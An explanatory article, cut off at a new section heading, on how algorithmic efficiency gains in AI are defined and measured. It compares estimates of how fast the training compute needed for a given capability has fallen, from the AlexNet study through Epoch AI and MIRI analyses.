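# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in AI and verifying them externally

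## What counts as an algorithmic efficiency gain in AI?

An algorithmic efficiency gain in AI is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance that does not come from better hardware. A developer who finds a better network design, or a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, can match last year's system with fewer arithmetic operations or build a better one with the same number. The size of these gains affects how soon others can afford a capability that only the richest developers can afford now, and how far AI would advance if the supply of chips stopped growing. Growth in computing power is fairly easy to track from outside a company, but efficiency is harder to track, partly because people use the term for several different quantities.

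### How much computation a model takes

Most recent work on algorithmic efficiency in AI concerns large language models. These are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token more accurately. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to good attempts. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

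The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) During training, each token costs about two FLOP per parameter on the way forward through the network, and about four more on the way back, when the software works out how to change each parameter. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens therefore needs about

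$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, an approximation that both *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) use. For example, Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so its training took roughly 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

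That figure leaves out post-training. The omission used to matter little because fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Developers have since relied far more on reinforcement learning. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that developers publish too little about the compute used for reinforcement learning for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

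What the computation buys is a lower loss. Loss (also log-perplexity) is the average error of the model's next-token predictions, which developers measure on text they have kept out of training. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. The usual form for language models is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where researchers fit $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ to the results of many training runs. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates with the entropy of natural text: language is partly unpredictable, and no model can get below that floor. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third the penalty for too little data.

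Because the exponents are small, a technique that cuts the loss by a few per cent looks like a large multiple when converted into the resources it replaces. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted a simpler law with no floor, gives an exponent of 0.095 for data. If the model is large enough not to be the bottleneck, doubling the data multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.095}$, or about 0.94, so a 6% cut in loss is equivalent to doubling the data. The conversion is accurate only where the fitted curve is, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical fits, with slopes that can differ between regimes, rather than as universal theorems.

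### The compute-equivalent gain

The conversion has a name, the compute-equivalent gain. In its simplest form it is the old method's compute divided by the new method's compute at equal performance:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old method needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²², the efficiency gain is a factor of 4.

Davidson and colleagues measure the efficiency gain from an improvement made after training by estimating how much training compute it replaces. For an improved model trained with compute $C$, they estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. The gain is $C'$ divided by $C$. One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken over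 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. This is a lower bound because nobody trained the plain model that would exactly match Toolformer. The gain is also limited to tasks where the tools help, whereas 20 times the training compute would have improved performance on nearly everything.

The definition leaves open which level of performance to compare methods at. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the increase in compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results with the decrease in compute that 2024 methods would allow while matching 2020 results. The two are equal if each FLOP used by the new method is worth the same number of old ones, say four, at every scale. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new curve is then the old one shifted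 sideways. If the new curve has a different slope, the two measures differ. For this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function $f(C)$, where the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$, so a single multiplier is the value of $f$ at one level of compute.

The measured gain also depends on the performance target. The same 2024 note cites image classification data in which the estimated pace of progress varies by a factor of ten with the accuracy the analyst chooses as the target. If the old method could never do the task at any scale, the ratio has no finite value.

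### Halving times and yearly factors

Some researchers report a gain as a yearly factor and others as a halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half. If the halving time is $h$ months, a year contains $12/h$ halvings, so the yearly factor is

$$F = 2^{12/h}, \qquad \text{and in reverse} \qquad h = \frac{12}{\log_2 F}.$$

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Factor over five years |
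|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 180 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 16 | 1 million |
| 2 months | 64 | 1 billion |

"Doubling time" in this literature usually means the same number of months as halving time, because efficiency doubles when the required compute halves. A yearly factor of 3 corresponds to about seven and a half months, the figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also arrives at. Estimates for language models range from roughly that pace to 60 times a year, or a halving about every two months. The higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The last column gives some idea of how much this difference matters.

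### The AlexNet study

The first well-known measurement of this kind was in image classification. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the performance of AlexNet as a fixed target. AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To meet the target, a network had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one needed to get there. They multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

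AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 and did about half as much arithmetic on each image. Multiplying the 22-fold reduction in passes by the 2-fold reduction in arithmetic per pass gives the headline figure of 44. GoogLeNet, an earlier record-holder, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it needed so few passes that its total was still 4.3 times lower.

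OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied the paper, lists the two totals as 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days. A teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the totals are about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ and 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. (An appendix table in the paper has the heading "teraflop/s-days" over numbers that only make sense in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP.)

The halving time can be calculated from the end points. A factor of 44 is $\log_2 44 \approx 5.46$ halvings. The post dates AlexNet to June 2012 and EfficientNet to May 2019, which is 83 months, so the halving time is 83 / 5.46 = 15.2 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16, but a halving time of exactly 16 months would give a gain of only 36 over the period. Fitting a line through all the record-holders, instead of using only the first and last, would probably explain the difference. The yearly factor changes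 little, from 1.73 with a halving time of 15.2 months to 1.68 with 16. Either way, efficiency improved faster than Moore's Law, the two-year doubling in what a dollar of hardware can do, which would have yielded a factor of 11.

The 44-fold gain is less certain than its two digits suggest. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule by which later networks adjust their parameters, which barely changed final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. On the other hand, when they used the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 as the target, they found a halving time of 17 months, close to the result for AlexNet's accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later fitted a statistical model and found that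 efficiency doubled about every nine months. The paper argues that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which tends to understate progress.

The factor of 44 also applies to only one task. In machine translation, the same method gave a factor of 61 over three years. The 44 covers only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used in the automated search through many candidate networks that produced EfficientNet's design.

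### Four quantities that go by the name of efficiency

The AlexNet study measured the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Efficiency gains can also be measured as the increase in capability at fixed compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, treats the two separately. Chinchilla is a clear example of the second kind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, which left the product $ND$ unchanged. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is a real gain in efficiency, but it is measured in points, and converting points into a multiple of compute requires a curve that relates the two.

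Efficiency can also be measured by the computation needed per answer. A model spends roughly two FLOP per parameter on each token it reads or writes, so Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, needs about a quarter as much computation to run. Chinchilla was also more efficient to train, but the two kinds of efficiency often conflict. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, yet developers now routinely train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run. This uses more training compute than is needed to reach the same loss, but it saves money every time a customer asks a question.

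Developers can also use more compute per answer in place of more training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, but it used about ten times as much compute per answer. Having a model write 100 solutions and a second program pick the best was equivalent to a 26-fold increase in training compute on a mathematics test, but it used 200 times as much compute per answer. Measuring only training compute would count both as efficiency gains and leave out the extra compute per answer.

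The remaining quantity is utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that does useful arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time idle, waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a developer trains Chinchilla on 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation the run takes 17 days. At 20% it takes 34 days and costs twice as much. Both runs use 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, because $6ND$ depends only on the model and the data, so a FLOP count misses the savings from better utilisation. It also misses the savings from doing arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets a chip do more operations each second.

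Progress can look quite different when measured in money. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest in which the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The FLOP needed for that accuracy fell by a factor of 10 in about four years. The price also reflects cheaper hardware, cheaper cloud rental and better utilisation, so they preferred to count FLOP when the aim was to isolate the effect of the algorithms.

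### Better algorithms or better data

Even an accurate FLOP count does not isolate algorithmic gains if the training data also change. In the AlexNet study, every network learned from the same 1.28 million images, so the gain came only from network design and training technique. Comparisons of language models lack this control because each developer chooses and filters its own text. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text improved results on science and engineering tests as much as a roughly 5-fold increase in training compute would have, with no new algorithm involved.

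Software progress is the wider term for all improvement that does not come from more or better hardware. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses it to cover algorithms, data quality and training techniques, and notes that people often call all of this "algorithmic progress". The February essay suggests that this label is probably a misnomer, because much of the improvement may come from the data.

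Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an awkward case. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a more than 30-fold efficiency gain because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

### Effective compute

Developers have been buying more chips and using them more efficiently, and effective compute measures the combined effect. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year, and the next year has 4 times the physical compute and methods that are 3 times as efficient. The new run uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but matching it with the first year's methods would take 12 × 10²⁵. Effective compute has grown 12 times, because the developer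 uses 4 times as many FLOP and each does 3 times as much. A second year of the same growth would bring the total increase to 144 times.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and pretraining efficiency about 3 times, for combined growth of more than 10 times a year. Over the four years it counts between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it puts the growth at about 10,000 times in physical compute and about 80 times in efficiency, which would multiply to about 800,000 times.

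Hernandez and Brown had made the same sort of calculation for 2012 to 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain on AlexNet's task up to 2018, to get 7.5 million. OpenAI's post compares the idea to adjusting money for inflation. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with reason. The 25-fold gain was measured on image classification, so it was a poor guide to efficiency gains in the largest runs of the time, which were increasingly about games and language.

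### Catch-up and frontier progress

A deeper difficulty is the meaning of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown define it as the compute it would have taken to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no better algorithms. Nobody ran that experiment, and the AlexNet figure instead measures how much less compute later methods needed to match AlexNet's performance.

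*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the speed at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Outsiders can estimate it from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods improve the largest and most capable models of the day. Measuring it requires guessing the results of training runs that never took place, usually by training a family of small models with the old methods, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating.

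The rates of catch-up and frontier progress need not be equal, and it isn't obvious which should be higher. Distillation helps companies catch up, and once one company has shown that something can work, others know it is worth trying. But frontier progress includes the step that first makes a capability possible, which catch-up measures leave out. Hernandez and Brown thought this step was the larger part of progress. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. This figure is a judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it.

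Mixing the two rates produces errors in estimates of effective compute. Suppose a developer's largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can reproduce most of that model's abilities with a small fraction of the compute, which counts as a large gain in a catch-up measure. As Epoch AI notes, however, distillation does not let the developer use another 10²⁵ FLOP to surpass the first model's abilities. Anyone who multiplies next year's compute budget by that gain will overestimate the effective compute available for training a more capable model.

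## How fast has the training compute needed for a given capability fallen?

The hardest part of estimating catch-up progress from outside is finding out how much training compute each model used. The developers of many leading models don't disclose it, so analysts must estimate it or leave those models out. Some researchers then fit one equation to all the models, while others choose a level of performance and track which model reaches it with the least training compute.

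### A scaling law that improves with time

Tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen performance level is simple, but the result depends heavily on the level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that in image classification, better algorithms seem to account for little of the progress when the target is easy and nearly all of it when the target is hard.

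*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT, avoids choosing a target by building progress into the scaling law itself. The team replaced the physical parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

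Here $Y$ is the publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the fit estimates the growth rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ along with the other constants. In this equation, a model from 2020 is equivalent to a bigger model trained on more text with the reference year's methods. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so the two growth rates add, and the halving time for compute is $\ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)$. For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective number of training tokens every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every $1/(1/24 + 1/12) = 8$ months.

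Ho's team collected results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text (two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank). About 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had the loss, date, parameter count and data size required for the equation. The team then removed about 50 more by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because near-identical models would have made the result look more certain than it was.

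They tried around 90 versions of the equation. To compare them, they left out one model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing one. The version they chose gives each body of text its own $A$ and $B$ but has a single rate of progress for all three, and its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the results held back. (It has no $E$, which the data were too thin to pin down. Leaving it out did not change the halving time in practice.)

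The chosen version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). When the team pooled the ten best versions, which fit the data about equally well, the median was similar at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year, so the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, also by Ho, gives the estimate as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, after a recalculation with updated data.

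The figure applies only to text prediction by models that have had no training beyond pretraining, and it includes gains from cleaner data as well as better algorithms. Extrapolating it over long periods requires caution. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the team saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also tested whether the rate had changed by allowing it to jump once, at the start of one year between 2016 and 2020. Only a jump in 2017 made a pronounced difference, and they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

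A more serious problem is that the equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate if developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the biggest models, the fit attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to model size and so underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those companies use less compute instead. Ho concedes the point in the February essay and thinks the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate, which would reduce 3 times a year to about 1.13 times.

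### One index for many tests

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a program or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks test such things more directly, but they wear out: once the leading models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale:

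$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

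The fit can compare models that never took the same test. For example, if GPT-2 and GPT-4 shared one benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 shared a harder one, the results are enough to place all three on the same scale. The data are 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team gave WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year.

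Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. According to its *Publications* page, Epoch AI last changed the index's method on 4 November 2026, when it switched to a Bayesian model to make the margins of error more reliable.

Neither dates nor compute enter the capability scores, so the team could then ask how the scores depend on compute. They used a straight line:

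$$C_m = k \log F_m + b_m$$

$F_m$ is the model's training compute in FLOP (the logarithm is natural), $k$ is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and $b_m$ is the combined quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$.

Estimating $k$ requires models that differ only in compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average is $k = 0.168$, so a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods raises a model's score by about 0.39 units. Getting from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's by increasing compute alone would take around 500 times as much. Among record-setting models not produced by distillation, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that the training compute needed for a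 given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

This estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company. With $k$ from LLaMA 2 alone (0.20), the yearly fall is 4-fold, and with $k$ from LLaMA 3.1 alone (0.12), it is 20-fold. A low $k$ raises the result in two ways. If compute adds little capability, more of the observed improvement must have come from elsewhere, and matching each unit of that improvement would take more compute. Ho's team could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much from its predecessors. They trusted it less but saw no good reason to exclude it. The intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50.

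Other reasonable analysis choices also change the estimate. When the team tracked the models with the highest $b$ at each date, rather than the highest capability, they got 9 times a year. When they estimated $k$ from all models with known compute, they got 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. They expected this to be too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20 times a year.

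As a check, they measured progress directly, without the equation. They sorted models into overlapping buckets 0.3 capability units wide, then selected the first model in each bucket and each later model that used less compute than all earlier ones in the bucket. In the ten buckets with enough models to fit a line, the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The two highest figures, 300-fold and 400-fold, came from neighbouring buckets, and no other exceeded 40-fold.

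The second check held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose. It grouped models into 19 buckets, each containing models within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of a given amount of compute. The best score in a bucket typically rose by 0.4 units a year, with a range across buckets of 0.1 to 1.6. With $k = 0.168$, a rise of 0.4 units is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, so the two checks roughly agree. The team considered both less reliable than their main estimate because so few models fall into each bucket.

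### How a wasteful model inflates the rate

To illustrate the bucket method with invented figures, suppose the first model to reach a certain index score used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later another model reaches the same score with 5 × 10²³. The training compute needed has fallen 40-fold, which is a factor of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ per year, or a halving time of about four and a half months.

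Now suppose that the first developer used four times as much compute as the best methods of the day required. Those methods could have reached the same score with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later improvements in methods then account for only a 10-fold fall, or 3.2 times a year, so the waste has doubled the measured rate. In general, if the first model used $w$ times as much compute as necessary, measuring from it over $t$ years multiplies the yearly rate by $w^{1/t}$. Over six months, the same fourfold waste would multiply the rate by 16.

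In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho's team uses this example to warn of what the method can produce when applied carelessly.

Whether to correct for waste depends on the question. Someone estimating how soon a company with fewer chips could match Grok 4 can use the uncorrected drop in compute, whether it came from the second developer's better methods or the first developer's waste. Someone measuring how fast methods are improving has to separate the two.

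### The case for 16 to 60 times a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, relies mainly on the direct method. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

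| Index score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26-fold |
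| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50, 55 and 60 | 2 each | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2- to 11-fold |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year. The figure of 60 comes from a weighted mean of their logarithms (57 before rounding). Scher set the weights by judgement and gave none to the top three thresholds. Removing just the threshold of 45 and keeping the other weights the same lowers the result to about 25 times a year. After considering other work, Scher forecast a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

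Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series as a sanity check. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, it was outperformed by a reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, a rate of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, so part of the compute had moved from training to use.

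A critic soon objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe that their developers made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute, which is the distortion in the invented example above. Scher had already recalculated every rate with each record-setting model removed in turn. Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at the threshold of 25, where another model has more influence on the rate. At thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, neither model affects the rates, which are still 17 to 26 times a year. When he left out both models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

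The critic then withdrew the claim, but pointed out that a drop from 57 to 44 is large for what is probably the effect of one model. Grok 3 is the starting point for the threshold of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that threshold about a week later with far less compute, on Epoch AI's estimates, and Scher agrees that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. Yet removing Grok 3 only lowers the rate at that threshold from 30,000 to about 3,000 times a year, which is still not believable. Whichever model comes first, the rate is unreliable because it comes from a line through a few models over less than seven months. Scher's reply answers the objection about Llama and Grok, but it does not make 60 a good summary of the data, and the median of 16 is much more robust.

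Scher and the critic ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open Chinese model, scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Scher expected the least training compute needed for a similar score to fall to about a twentieth of that within a year, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. The critic added that even the smaller drop would overstate progress in algorithms, because later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and to use more compute per answer.

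### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Capability index | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Same, regression on compute and date | Capability index | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Same, capability buckets | Capability index | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
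| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) to 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 across thresholds |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Part of the disagreement comes from missing compute figures. OpenAI's o1 is absent from Scher's main data because there is no good estimate of its compute. It would have been the first model in Grok 3's tier and may well have used less compute than Grok 3. If so, including it would have made the line for that tier start lower and fall less steeply. Missing figures can also make the decline look too slow, if an efficient closed model that belongs at the end of a line is left out. The problem is clearer at the bottom of the index, where GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10,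 15 and 20 because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no compute figure. The lines for these thresholds therefore start from a model much bigger than was needed to reach them.

Errors in the available compute figures can also bias the estimate. The direct method picks the lowest compute at each date, so a model whose compute is understated is likely to set a record, while one whose compute is overstated usually drops out unnoticed. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong entries. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates, as did Ho's team, so the similarity between his median of 16 and their median of 10 is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

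Measured progress can range from fast to almost none, depending on the benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute on six benchmarks. They fitted a curve to earlier generations and tested it on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the old curve still held, and the share of later models scoring at or below it was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. The four stable benchmarks alone would show little sign that compute requirements were falling.

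A mixed index such as the one Scher used is biased against older models because it includes tasks, such as operating software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho's team compared capability estimates from benchmarks that developers advertise with estimates from benchmarks that they don't. The advertised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equal to about two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about tuning to particular tests, but it doesn't show that benchmarks resemble work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

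Post-training is probably the largest single reason that later estimates put the efficiency gain at 10 times a year or more, while the 2012–2023 estimate puts it at 3. The 2012–2023 estimate excludes post-training. The later ones include its effect on benchmark scores but mostly leave out the compute it uses. Scher thought that for most models in his data, post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, that gain multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2, enough to raise it from 3 times a year to nearly 10. A study of 2023 to 2025 includes the whole gain, but the period is too short to show how often gains of that size will occur.

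The remaining differences come from statistical assumptions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The method measures algorithmic progress as the performance improvement that compute doesn't explain, so any error in the estimated effect of compute becomes an error in estimated progress, as the LLaMA families show. The fitted equations also assume that an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs, which retraining experiments call into question.

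Ho's best guess in the February essay, 10 times a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, is a judgement about all of this evidence. He doesn't claim much precision for it, but he thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches all suggest it. One comparison he gives needs little statistical modelling: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, which used the same training compute, and this works out at a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Falling prices suggest a similar pace, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about 3 times a year to algorithms. For catch-up progress since 2023, about 10 times a year seems a fair estimate, with pretraining alone nearer 3, though neither number measures frontier progress.

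### Estimates in use in late 2026

Researchers were still using these figures in the second half of 2026. In late November, Epoch AI's page on software progress listed no estimate of the rate later than the February essay. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, gives 2 to 6 times, based on a 2024 study. These ranges can lead to very different estimates of how long a legal threshold for training compute will stay useful. At 3 times a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. At 60 times a year, the same fall would take less than seven months.

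*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without additional chips or human researchers. In the model, the answer depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli ran the model many times, drawing each input from its plausible range, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of runs. It did so in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

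## Where do the gains come from, and do they depend on scale?

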